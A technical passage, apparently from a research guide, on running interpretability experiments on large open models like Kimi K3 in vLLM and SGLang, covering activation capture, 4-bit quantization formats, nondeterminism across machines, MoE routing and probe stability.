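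Moving data off the GPU can also become a bottleneck. Goodfire's recording of one layer produced about 200 megabytes per second per node before compression. Recording all 61 layers of Kimi K2 would have produced about 12 gigabytes per second, faster than many disks can write, and 2.6 petabytes in total. In a prefill test by Yu and colleagues, a small set of hooks added 13 to 32 percent to the running time, while 325 hooks, including attention patterns, added 575 to 726 percent. DMI-Lib's background copying couldn't prevent the larger slowdown, because the GPU produced data faster than its link to the host could carry it.

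### What vLLM, SGLang and NNsight now offer

vLLM gained its own way of saving the residual stream in version 0.18.0. A maintainer closed an earlier proposal by Liu in its favour in March 2026. The feature reuses code for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens for the large model to check. Some draft models take the large model's activations as input, so vLLM already had a way to pass them on. According to Schmitt-Ulms, the new feature passes them to a dummy draft model that does no computation and simply stores them in its own KV cache, from which vLLM writes them to disk.

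vLLM can save a model's activations, and its *Hidden State Extraction* lists offline analysis of models among the uses. The activations are in a cache, so vLLM automatically handles batching, chunked prefill and reused prompts. The feature can't steer the model, and it saves activations only for the prompt. To get them for generated text, a researcher has to send the finished answer back as a prompt and ask for one more token. The original version also worked only on a single node and paused the model while writing to disk.

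IBM found that vLLM Hook returned numerically equivalent activations without the extra GPU memory, and responded faster when a researcher wanted only the last token. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* reports a similar comparison for DMI-Lib. On Qwen3-4B, DMI-Lib captured about 13 times as much data per token, including queries, keys and values, and worked during decode as well as prefill. Developers of competing tools made both comparisons, but the difference in coverage follows from the designs.

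Expert routing is easier to get. vLLM's *routed experts replay* describes an option that returns the IDs of the experts each token used in every MoE layer, for both prompts and generated text. SGLang has a similar option. Neither returns the router's scores for the experts it didn't choose. Researchers would need those scores to tell how close a routing decision was. OrigaMI can read and change them, although Blum and colleagues tested this only on Mixtral, a much smaller MoE model.

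SGLang can also return the residual stream with a response and attach a researcher's own PyTorch hooks at startup. SGLang's *Model Hooks* suggests using the hooks to log activations or export them to other software. The hooks run on every forward pass and apply to the whole batch, so the researcher has to work out which rows belong to which request. CUDA graphs also have to be off for the hooks to work during decode.

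NNsight can run experiments locally on vLLM or send them to a shared service. NDIF, the project behind NNsight, rewrote the local vLLM support in December 2025 and added tensor parallelism. When UK AISI released vLLM-Lens, NNsight's vLLM version still lacked pipeline parallelism, which most multi-node layouts use. NNsight's advantage is that researchers can write new experiments in ordinary Python without changing the tool.

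### Choosing a route

None of these methods of using a serving engine provides gradients. A gradient measures how much a result, such as the score for "Paris", would change if each activation changed slightly. Researchers use gradients to estimate the importance of thousands of components at once. PyTorch computes them by working backwards through the model, which requires the activations from the forward pass and a backward version of every operation. Serving engines discard most activations immediately, and many of their fastest kernels have no backward version.

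Researchers who need gradients therefore have to use Transformers or training software. For Kimi K3, that could mean converting the 4-bit weights to BF16 and renting several times as many GPUs. A slower alternative is to change one component at a time and measure the effect. Testing each of K3's 93 layers takes 93 forward passes per text, which is practical in a fast engine. Testing every expert in every layer would take more than 80,000 passes per text.

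Developers have tested vLLM-Lens and Goodfire's modified SGLang on trillion-parameter models, OrigaMI on a model with 123 billion parameters, Desai and colleagues' system on one with 70 billion, and DMI-Lib on one with 14 billion. A researcher who chooses one of the last three for GLM-5 or Kimi K3 will probably have to adapt it.

In the table, "single heads" means the queries, keys, values or output of individual attention heads. "Custom hook" means the researcher has to write the code. K3's linear-attention layers have no attention patterns, so no route can supply them.

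| Route | Residual stream | Single heads | Attention patterns | Expert routing | Gradients | Editing during generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers with hooks | yes | yes | yes, with slower unfused attention | yes | yes | yes |
| NNsight on vLLM | yes | yes | not directly | yes | no | yes |
| vLLM's own options | prompt only | no | no | chosen experts | no | no |
| SGLang's own options | yes | custom hook | no | chosen experts | no | custom hook |
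| vLLM-Lens | yes | no | no | no | no | yes, per request |
| vLLM Hook v1 | yes | queries and keys | recomputed for selected heads | no | no | yes |
| OrigaMI | yes | yes | weights above a threshold | router scores | no | yes |
| DMI-Lib | yes | yes | no | custom hook | no | no |
| Desai and colleagues | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |

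## Which numerical version of a model is the real one?

Many of the largest recent models have no public 16-bit original. A researcher who needs gradients from Kimi K3, for example, may have to convert its 4-bit weights to BF16 first. Meta did release Llama 3.1 405B in BF16, so anyone who quantized it could compare the result with the original.

### Large models released in low precision

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* that DeepSeek-V3 was the first model of its size to be trained successfully in FP8. OpenAI's gpt-oss models store their experts in MXFP4. Zhang and colleagues found no public documentation of how OpenAI trained the larger one, so they treat reports that it was also trained in 4 bits as a rumour. Moonshot AI chose INT4 for the experts of Kimi K2 Thinking. INT4 is also the native format of Kimi K2.6,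 a later model, according to AMD's converted version, *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4*.

For K3, Moonshot AI lists MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations. MXFP8 is an 8-bit format with a shared scale for each block of 32 numbers. The company trained K3 with these formats from supervised fine-tuning onward. In that stage, which follows pretraining, a model learns from example answers.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro with 4-bit experts and most other parameters in FP8. But it lists the Base version, which is only pretrained, as mixed FP8, without the 4-bit experts. A researcher who compares the two to study the effect of later training is therefore also comparing two precisions. Rounding the Base model's experts to MXFP4 would be a useful control.

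On Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, a user asked whether the company would release the 16-bit K3, and others replied that the 4-bit version is the model. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, hudabey's repackaged copy of the weights, also states that no higher-precision release exists. Moonshot AI probably has a more precise copy internally, because this kind of training normally needs one, but that copy is not simply a better K3.

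### Encoding a block in MXFP4

MXFP4 and NVFP4 use block scaling, in which a short run of numbers shares one scale. In MXFP4, each block has 32 numbers and its scale is always a power of two. The four bits for each number can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.15. With the scale rule that Zhang and colleagues use, the encoding works as follows:

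1. Divide the largest absolute value by 6, the largest 4-bit value. This gives 0.025.
2. Round up to the next power of two, 1/32, and store it as the scale.
3. Divide all 32 weights by 1/32 and round each result to the nearest 4-bit value.

To use a weight, the software multiplies its 4-bit value by the scale. The table shows six of the 32 weights, with the NVFP4 results for comparison.

| Original weight | Divided by 1/32 | 4-bit value | Weight in MXFP4 | Weight in NVFP4 |
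|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.150 | 4.80 | 4 | 0.1250 | 0.1523 |
| −0.070 | −2.24 | −2 | −0.0625 | −0.0762 |
| 0.040 | 1.28 | 1.5 | 0.0469 | 0.0381 |
| 0.020 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.0254 |
| 0.007 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.0127 |
| −0.003 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

NVFP4 uses the same 4-bit values as MXFP4 but has a scale for every 16 numbers, and that scale can take eight values between one power of two and the next. It also has one scale for the whole matrix, which this example leaves out. The 16-number scale here is about 0.0254, close to the ideal 0.025. The largest weight is off by 1.6 percent in NVFP4 and 17 percent in MXFP4. A single weight can still be less accurate in NVFP4, as 0.020 is.

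*Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026), a paper by Meta researchers, measured both differences on numbers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Halving the block length reduced the share of activations that became zero from 20 to 13 percent. The finer scale improved the ratio of signal to rounding error by 3 to 4 decibels, cutting the squared error by half or slightly more.

The name MXFP4 doesn't fully determine the stored numbers either. The standard's usual rule can leave a block's largest number above 6 after scaling, and then clips it to 6. If a block's largest weight is 0.22, the standard rule stores it as 0.1875, while Zhang and colleagues' rule stores it as 0.25.

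### Quantization-aware training

Post-training quantization rounds a finished model once. In quantization-aware training, the rounding happens at every training step, so the weights can adapt to it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the procedure for that model's experts:

1. The training software keeps a master copy of the weights at 32 bits.
2. For each forward pass, it rounds the master copy to MXFP4 and converts the result to FP8 for the arithmetic.
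3. It computes gradients for the rounded weights and applies them to the master copy as if no rounding had happened.

The last step, called the straight-through estimator, is necessary because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the true gradient is almost always zero. In the block above, a master weight of 0.038 rounds to 0.0313. If training raises the master weight by 0.0005 at a time, the rounded weight stays the same for two steps. On the third, the master weight passes the midpoint at 0.0391 and the rounded weight jumps to 0.0469.

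The training software therefore measures the errors of the rounded model and uses the master copy to track small updates. DeepSeek also used the 4-bit weights directly when the model generated text during reinforcement learning, so that it behaved as it would in deployment. If DeepSeek published the master copy, a researcher who ran it would be studying a model that DeepSeek had never directly optimised. It might behave almost identically, but it would be no more the original than the 4-bit version is.

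### Weights, activations and kernels

A model's results depend on the downloaded weights, the format of the activations that the software multiplies by those weights, and the kernel that does the multiplication. A numerical version of a model is therefore a combination of all three.

Converting K3's experts from MXFP4 to BF16 doesn't change the value of any weight. Each 4-bit value needs at most two significant binary digits, and multiplying it by MXFP4's power-of-two scale adds none, so the result fits within BF16's eight. INT4 and NVFP4 use scales with more digits, so converting those formats to BF16 can require some rounding.

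But converting to BF16 usually removes the 8-bit rounding of activations. With MXFP8 activations and a block scale of 1, an activation of 1.07 becomes 1.125, because the common 8-bit format has steps of 1/8 just above 1. In BF16, it becomes about 1.0703. A BF16 copy of K3 therefore has exactly the published weights, but its activations are more precise than those K3 was trained with.

The choice of GPU can have the same effect. Hopper chips such as the H200 have to unpack 4-bit weights before using them, and the software often multiplies the unpacked weights by 16-bit activations. Even on newer GPUs, the software can run the same checkpoint with different activation precisions. LMSYS describes kernels for K3 that combine 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, but its reinforcement-learning setup runs the experts through Marlin, a family of kernels that normally uses 16-bit activations. *Kimi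 K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a heavily compressed copy, lets users run the same files with either 8-bit or 16-bit activations.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, tested activation formats separately. Its developers gave a 375-billion-parameter model the same NVFP4 weights in three variants and compared each variant's average score on three benchmarks with that of the BF16 original:

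| Activations | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| 4-bit | −0.74 points |
| 8-bit | −0.07 points |
| 16-bit | +0.75 points |

The developers plausibly attribute the loss to the 4-bit activations, but differences of this size may be mostly noise. The variant with 16-bit activations beat the original by as much as the variant with 4-bit activations fell short of it, and rounding the weights is unlikely to have improved the model. The developers released the 4-bit variant anyway because Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use their fast 4-bit arithmetic only when weights and activations both have 4 bits.

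A researcher with H200s can emulate the missing rounding in software. *KBBQ* (2026), a paper on 4-bit quantization, did this for MXFP4 by rounding weights and activations to the values the format allows, storing them in BF16, and multiplying them with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. For K3, the researcher would round the experts' inputs to MXFP8 in the same way. Emulation takes extra time and does not reproduce the order in which the developer's kernel adds numbers, which can also change results slightly.

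### Kimi K3 in NVFP4

NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* (2026) converts K3's experts from MXFP4 to NVFP4 for Blackwell GPUs. This can be lossless if the scales are within NVFP4's narrower range. NVFP4 can represent MXFP4's power-of-two scales exactly, so each block of 32 values can become two blocks of 16 with the same scale and the same 4-bit values. NVIDIA does not state whether every expert weight stayed the same.

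NVIDIA also reduced the main attention matrices from BF16 to FP8, and the recipe includes a scale for the experts' inputs, which suggests that these activations went from 8 bits to 4. The comparison below therefore measures the combined effect of all the changes, not just the change from MXFP4 to NVFP4.

| Benchmark | Original K3 | NVFP4 version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.2 | 92.8 | −0.4 |
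| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.4 | 58.6 | +0.2 |
| Tau2-bench Telecom (customer service with tools) | 80.6 | 79.8 | −0.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 75.0 | 75.1 | +0.1 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 74.4 | 74.9 | +0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.3 | 80.2 | −0.1 |

The average difference is −0.1 points. NVIDIA gives no error bars and does not say how many times it ran each test. It must have run GPQA Diamond more than once, because the test has 198 questions and no whole number of correct answers gives 93.21 percent. These results rule out a large loss of ability on these benchmarks, but two versions can score the same while giving different answers to individual questions.

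The test setup affected scores much more than the format did. Moonshot AI reports 81.6 for K3 on MMMU-Pro and 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which are 6.6 and 8 points higher than NVIDIA measured for the same original checkpoint. If NVIDIA had compared its converted model with Moonshot AI's published scores, it would have seen a large drop in scores that quantization did not cause.

vessl's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8* has this weakness. The company converted K3 for H200s, with INT4 experts and FP8 activations, and compared it with the published scores. INT4 has evenly spaced values, so the conversion has to round the experts again. If the largest 4-bit value of 6 becomes the integer 7, for example, then 0.5 becomes the equivalent of 0.86. Three of the four scores were 0.6 to 1.8 points lower than Moonshot AI's, and the long-text score was 7.3 points higher. All four were within two standard errors, and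 vessl warns readers not to take the higher score as an improvement. On sixteen H200s, with eight requests at once, this version generated 327.5 tokens per second and the native checkpoint 277.7. Both are far faster than the 43.9 that the H200 user measured in July, although the prompts and answers differed.

### Three different models called Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4

AMD unpacked Kimi K2.6 from its native INT4 to BF16, then quantized both the weights and the activations to MXFP4. This rounds the weights in a way that Moonshot AI's training did not account for. For example, if a block's INT4 and MXFP4 scales are equal, a stored 5 has to be rounded to 4 or 6.

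wafer-ai's *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* took the same route and tested the result on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Over three runs, it averaged 93.55 percent, compared with 93.96 for the reference, a difference of about five problems. But the reference was not Moonshot AI's INT4 model. wafer-ai had made it from the same unpacked BF16 weights by converting them to FP8, so the test compares two conversions with each other.

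Another user published a third version, *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4*. All three keep the attention blocks in BF16, but their recipes treat other parts differently:

| Version | Router | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | BF16 | MXFP4 |
| wafer-ai | MXFP4 | BF16 |
| *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4* | BF16 | BF16 |

The router's precision could matter for a study of which experts a model uses, because a small error in the router's scores can change which experts it picks. If a paper names only "Kimi K2.6 in MXFP4", readers can't tell which of these models it covers.

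### Choosing a version for a study

For a claim about "Kimi K3", the obvious candidate is the developer's checkpoint, run the way the developer runs it. Moonshot AI adapted K3 to MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations during training, and NVIDIA's hosted copy uses the same formats. But outsiders can rarely reproduce a developer's whole setup, because they don't know every kernel behind its API and the developer can change those kernels at any time. Moonshot AI also says it chose these formats for broad hardware compatibility, so it evidently expected people to run K3 on many kinds of machine.

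Researchers studying harm to the public have good reason to test the version most people use instead of the original. If a conversion weakens a model's refusals, its users face that risk regardless of how the original behaves. But it is hard to find out which version most people use. Hugging Face shows 1,893 downloads in a month for NVIDIA's K3 conversion and 569 for vessl's, but one download could serve a single researcher or thousands of customers. Most people use a hosted model, and hosts decide which version to run and with what limits. Featherless, for example, lists its copy of Moonshot AI's K3 as FP8, with a limit of 32,000 tokens instead of a million.

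A researcher can also treat K3 as a family of versions and expect a finding to hold across them. This suits most interpretability research, which aims to describe something the model learned. If steering K3 works with 8-bit activations and fails with 16-bit ones, the researcher has probably found an effect of the rounding. It is hard to decide which versions belong to the family. A failure in the 2.5-bit copy would be weak evidence against a claim about K3, but a researcher who excludes versions after seeing the results can make almost any finding appear to hold.

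The most practical approach is to use the developer's checkpoint and activation format for the main result, choose one or two other versions in advance, and repeat the central measurement on them. The same weights with BF16 activations are a good first choice for the repeat, since many researchers will run K3 that way. Each repeat needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference from chance. If K3 misbehaves in 25 of 100 runs in one version and 15 of 100 in another, the difference could easily be chance. Researchers who can test only one version should name it in the conclusion. Studies of harm should use the version that the relevant people use, if researchers can identify it.

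### What a paper should report

To let others rebuild the version, a paper should give:

- the repository and the exact revision of the weights, because owners can replace files without changing the name
- the format of each part of the model, including the router and shared experts, and the script for any conversion
- the format of the activations in each type of layer, and of the KV cache
- the serving engine's version, its kernels, any patches and the type of GPU
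- whether low-precision arithmetic ran on the hardware or in emulation

AMD's *Kimi-K3-Quark-MXFP4-AttnFP8*, a version of K3 with 4-bit activations, scored 96.36 percent on GSM8K, compared with 96.82 for the original. To reproduce the score, users have to edit a line in vLLM that forces emulation. Without that edit, the model may run on a different kernel from the one AMD tested. For its own K3 conversion, NVIDIA lists the vLLM build, the full launch command, a required patch and the FP8 format of the KV cache.

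Researchers who say that a conversion left the weights unchanged should publish a way to check this. For example, hudabey rearranged K3's files for another program and included a script that picks experts at random, compares their bytes with those in Moonshot AI's release, and confirms that both copies unpack to identical numbers. Anyone with both sets of files can run the script without a GPU cluster.

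## Do the same weights give the same results on different machines?

Two machines can produce different text from identical copies of a model's weights. Computers round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms, and that order can differ between machines. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers together first and then adding 1 gives about 1.0078, while adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1.

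- If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it gets 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

GPUs usually keep running totals at 32 bits, so the differences inside a single sum are much smaller than this. But they then round the finished total to 16 bits, and a tiny difference can change whether it rounds up or down.

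### What changes the order of addition

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025), reports that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits each time. It shows that differences in results mostly don't come from thousands of GPU cores working at once and finishing in an unpredictable order, as many people believe. The order of the calculations changes when the set-up changes, and this can change the results.

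Changes in batch size are the most common cause of different results. When a kernel has many tokens to process, it can have each core compute whole sums. With few tokens, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds up their partial totals. A serving engine batches whatever requests are running, so the same prompt can give different results at busy and quiet times.

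The number of GPUs can also affect the results because it can change the order in which numbers are added. To add eight numbers, one GPU might go from left to right, while two GPUs would add four each and then combine the totals. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* that tensor parallelism has this effect but pipeline parallelism does not, because a pipeline doesn't split a layer's sums between GPUs.

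Different GPU types use different instructions for multiplying matrices, and different engines use different kernels. *EigenAI* (2026) ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines with identical software and got identical results in all 10,000 runs. Token scores differed by about one ten-millionth between an A100 and an H100.

### From rounding errors to different answers

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, with no deliberate randomness, so a rounding difference matters only when the top two scores are almost equal. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured how often this happens by running fixed texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B, first one at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19 percent), and at all 62 the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. Running the texts one at a time again gave the same results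 as the first run.

If every token had a 0.19 percent chance of changing, about 85 percent of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one change. After the first change, the model continues from a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared 512-token answers that Llama 3.1 8B generated with and without batching. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but almost no consecutive tokens matched after it.

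Thinking Machines Lab saw the same pattern in a much larger model. It asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of BF16 accuracy across set-ups on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The runs that used random sampling covered six set-ups.

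| Model | One greedy run | Mean of 16 sampled runs | Mean of 64 sampled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.72 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.51 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.92 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The first two are reasoning models, whose long answers give small differences more chances to affect the result. A spread of 9 points is about what 30 coin flips would produce. This suggests that changing the set-up acts like drawing another random answer, and doesn't make the model consistently better or worse. Averaging many runs therefore removes most of the problem, while a single greedy run looks more precise than it is.

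More precise arithmetic also helps. In 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), only 2.2 percent of the first model's answers to another set of mathematics problems differed between set-ups, compared with over 90 percent in BF16. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues reduced the memory use by storing weights at 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. Even this may require too much memory for a model that barely fits on its GPUs.

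### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Batch-invariant kernels add each token's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. Both vLLM and SGLang now offer a batch-invariant mode, which a researcher can turn on with a single setting.

The slowdown from deterministic inference depends on the workload. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test with Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang's version. Gond and colleagues found a larger slowdown when one request out of eleven needed deterministic output. SGLang had to use the slower kernels for the whole batch, and throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

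Newer designs try to keep using the fast kernels. Gond and colleagues' system generates tokens normally, recomputes them in blocks of fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. It never had to go back for more than half of requests. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable shape, so most of the ordinary kernels add numbers in the same order each time.

The modes in vLLM and SGLang do not yet work for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each engine gave exactly the same token scores when it processed the same text in different ways. The table shows how many comparisons matched in vLLM with its usual attention kernel.

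| Model and mode | Different batches | Prompt split differently | Prefill against decode | Reused cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |

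vLLM's *Batch Invariance* includes DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b among the models it lists as tested, but not Gemma 3, GLM-5 or any Kimi model. The feature is still in beta, and a researcher using Kimi K3 should test it before relying on it.

Differences between prefill and decode affect researchers who collect an answer's activations by sending it back as a prompt, as vLLM's built-in option requires. In default mode, these activations will usually differ slightly from those the model computed while generating the answer.

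Batch invariance also doesn't make results match across different numbers of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on the same AIME problems with the same random seeds, using 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count. These produced an average of 12 different answers per problem with ordinary kernels and 7.9 with batch-invariant ones. The team's kernels, which add numbers in a fixed tree-shaped order within and between GPUs, made all 12 answers identical but increased running time by 22 to 63 percent.

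### Changed routing in mixture-of-experts models

A tiny change in a layer's input usually causes only a small change in its output in a dense model, but in an MoE model it can also change which experts run. For example, if the 16th- and 17th-highest router scores for a token in a layer of Kimi K3 are 0.5012 and 0.5011, lowering the first by 0.0002 replaces one of the token's 16 experts.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang, then ran the same texts through the training software Megatron. About 10 percent of the routers' decisions differed between the two programs, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

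The team also tested whether routing caused the differences in the models' output. It measured the differences with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Between SGLang and Megatron, the divergence was 0.0015 for the MoE model and 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. When Megatron was made to use the experts that SGLang had chosen, the MoE model's divergence halved to 0.00075, so differences in routing account for much of the mismatch. A researcher who generates text in a serving engine and computes gradients elsewhere could do the same, since vLLM and SGLang can return the IDs of the chosen experts.

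There is weaker evidence that batching alone makes MoE models less stable. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran a prompt in a series of different batches, counted the distinct answers, and repeated the series five times for each model. Of the dense models, Qwen3-8B gave one answer per series and Qwen3-14B gave two. Of the MoE models, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two and gpt-oss-20b gave three or four. The models differ in other ways, and the experiment did not record which experts the MoE models used.

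It is also unclear whether K3's 896 experts per layer make it especially sensitive. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) trained small models with 8 to 64 experts, with total and active sizes held fixed. Early in training, near-ties rose from 2.7 to 23.3 percent of routing decisions as the number of experts increased. Yet changing how training was split across GPUs did not affect the final predictions of models with more experts any more than those of models with fewer, apparently because many small experts were interchangeable. If this holds for K3, its answers may be fairly stable even though its expert choices are hard to reproduce. A study of what individual experts do would then be at much greater risk than one of the residual stream.

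### What happens to a probe

A probe trained on activations from Transformers and used in vLLM receives slightly different inputs from those it learned on. Most of its verdicts should stay the same, because only scores close to its threshold can cross it. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measured how often verdicts changed when only the batch size or the precision changed:

| Change between runs | On the prompt | At the 20th generated token, same text | At the 20th generated token, different text |
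|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in FP32 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Batch size, in FP16 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 15.8% |
| Batch size, in BF16 | 0.14% | 0.28% | 13.2% |
| FP32 to BF16 | 0.12% | 0.24% | 12.9% |

When both runs contained the same text, BF16 rounding changed at most about one probe verdict in 350. Most changes occurred because the model generated different text. Across all texts, changing the batch size in BF16 flipped 3.6 percent of verdicts at the 20th token, which implies that about a quarter of the texts had already diverged. To compare probes across machines, researchers should therefore generate the text once and run the same tokens through the model on each machine.

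Switching engines could have a larger effect than changing the batch size. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) generated about a million tokens on each of several set-ups, then checked each token against the one vLLM would have chosen on an H200 with the same earlier text and random seed. Over 98 percent matched, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest disagreements between Transformers and vLLM were about as big as those from storing the KV cache in FP8. A researcher who avoids an FP8 cache to keep an MoE model's outputs accurate may introduce just as much error by changing engines.

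### A comparison that takes about an hour

A group can measure the mismatch for its own model before starting an experiment. It needs only one set of GPUs if each engine fits on them, because it can save the results from one engine and then load the other. If the software already works, loading the model will probably take longer than running the texts.

1. Choose about 50 texts of 200 tokens from the planned experiment, and save their token IDs. Giving both engines these IDs rules out differences in how they split or format the text.
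2. Run each text alone, twice, on the first set-up. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* points out, without this control a researcher can't tell the effect of batching from ordinary variation between runs. The two runs should match exactly.
3. Run the texts again in a batch of 32. The difference from the first run shows how much variation to expect within one engine.
4. Run the same tokens on the second set-up, using prefill only.
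5. For each token and layer, divide the length of the difference between the two activation vectors by the length of the first vector. Record the median and the largest values.
6. Compare the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and count how many of the probe's verdicts change.

For K3, the residual stream from all 93 layers takes about 13 gigabytes per run. The differences should start small and grow gradually through the layers. Other patterns usually point to a mistake or a specific cause:

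| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Layers match only after shifting one set by one | different layer numbering |
| Only the last layer differs greatly | one engine saved it after the final rescaling |
| All layers differ greatly, and shifting doesn't help | different tokens, or only part of the residual stream |
| A few tokens jump at an MoE layer | different experts |
| All tokens jump at one layer | a different number format or kernel in that layer |

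The first two mistakes are easy to make. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) had to match layer 11 in TransformerLens with entry 12 in Transformers, because entry 0 holds the vectors from before the first layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes that for Qwen2 and Llama models, only the last entry in Transformers has gone through the final normalisation.

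If switching engines changes no more of the probe's verdicts than batching does, the group can use the probe as it is. If more verdicts change, the group can collect new activations in the engine it plans to use and retrain the probe on them, or at least reset the probe's threshold. For a steering experiment, the group should also repeat the unsteered condition on both set-ups, enough times to see whether the behaviour's rate differs between them.

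## Does quantization change what interpretability methods find?

GLM-5's main release takes up 1.49 terabytes, so a researcher with eight H100s can fit the model in GPU memory only after rounding its weights to about 4 bits. A steering vector or SAE made on the original may not work on the rounded copy, and a finding about the copy may not hold for the original. Experiments so far suggest that steering vectors change little at 8 bits and moderately at 4, while SAE features are more fragile. But these experiments used models with at most 12 billion parameters, and none tested FP8 or a mixture-of-experts model.

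All of these experiments use post-training quantization. They have little bearing on Kimi K3, because Moonshot AI trained it with 4-bit weights.

### Round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ

Round-to-nearest is the simplest way to quantize a model. It replaces each weight w with a whole number of steps of size s:

s = largest absolute weight in the row ÷ q

rounded weight = s × round(w ÷ s)

Here q is the largest whole number the format allows, which is 7 for 4 bits and 127 for 8 bits. If the largest weight in a row of the matrix is 0.70, the step at 4 bits is 0.1, and a weight of 0.34 rounds to three steps, or 0.30. At 8 bits, the step is about 0.0055, and the same weight rounds to 62 steps, or 0.3417.

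Round-to-nearest rounds each weight separately, but a layer's output depends on sums of many weights multiplied by their inputs. GPTQ reduces the error in those sums. It runs sample texts through the model to find which inputs tend to rise and fall together. It then rounds the weights in sequence, adjusting those not yet rounded to compensate for the error.

Suppose two weights are both 0.34 and their inputs are almost always equal, so together they contribute 0.68 times the input. Round-to-nearest gives 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. GPTQ rounds one weight to 0.30, adds the missing 0.04 to the other, and rounds the resulting 0.38 to 0.40. The total is 0.70, which is much closer to 0.68.

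AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) also uses sample texts, but to find unusually large inputs, which magnify any error in the weights they multiply. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales the inputs down by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the weight of 0.34 becomes 0.68 and rounds to 0.70, which has the same effect as a weight of 0.35. A factor that is too large would make the rounding step coarser for the whole row, so AWQ searches for one that protects these weights without adding too much error to the others.

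Many interpretability studies instead use the bitsandbytes library, which needs no sample texts. Its 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), keeps the few dimensions with extreme activations at higher precision. Its 4-bit format, NF4, spaces its values more closely near zero, where most weights are.

### SAE features after rounding

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether an SAE trained on a full-precision model still finds the same features after rounding. The test used two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, each with one publicly available SAE for the residual stream at a single layer. It worked as follows:

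1. Duan rounded the model's weights with round-to-nearest, at each precision from 8 to 4 bits.
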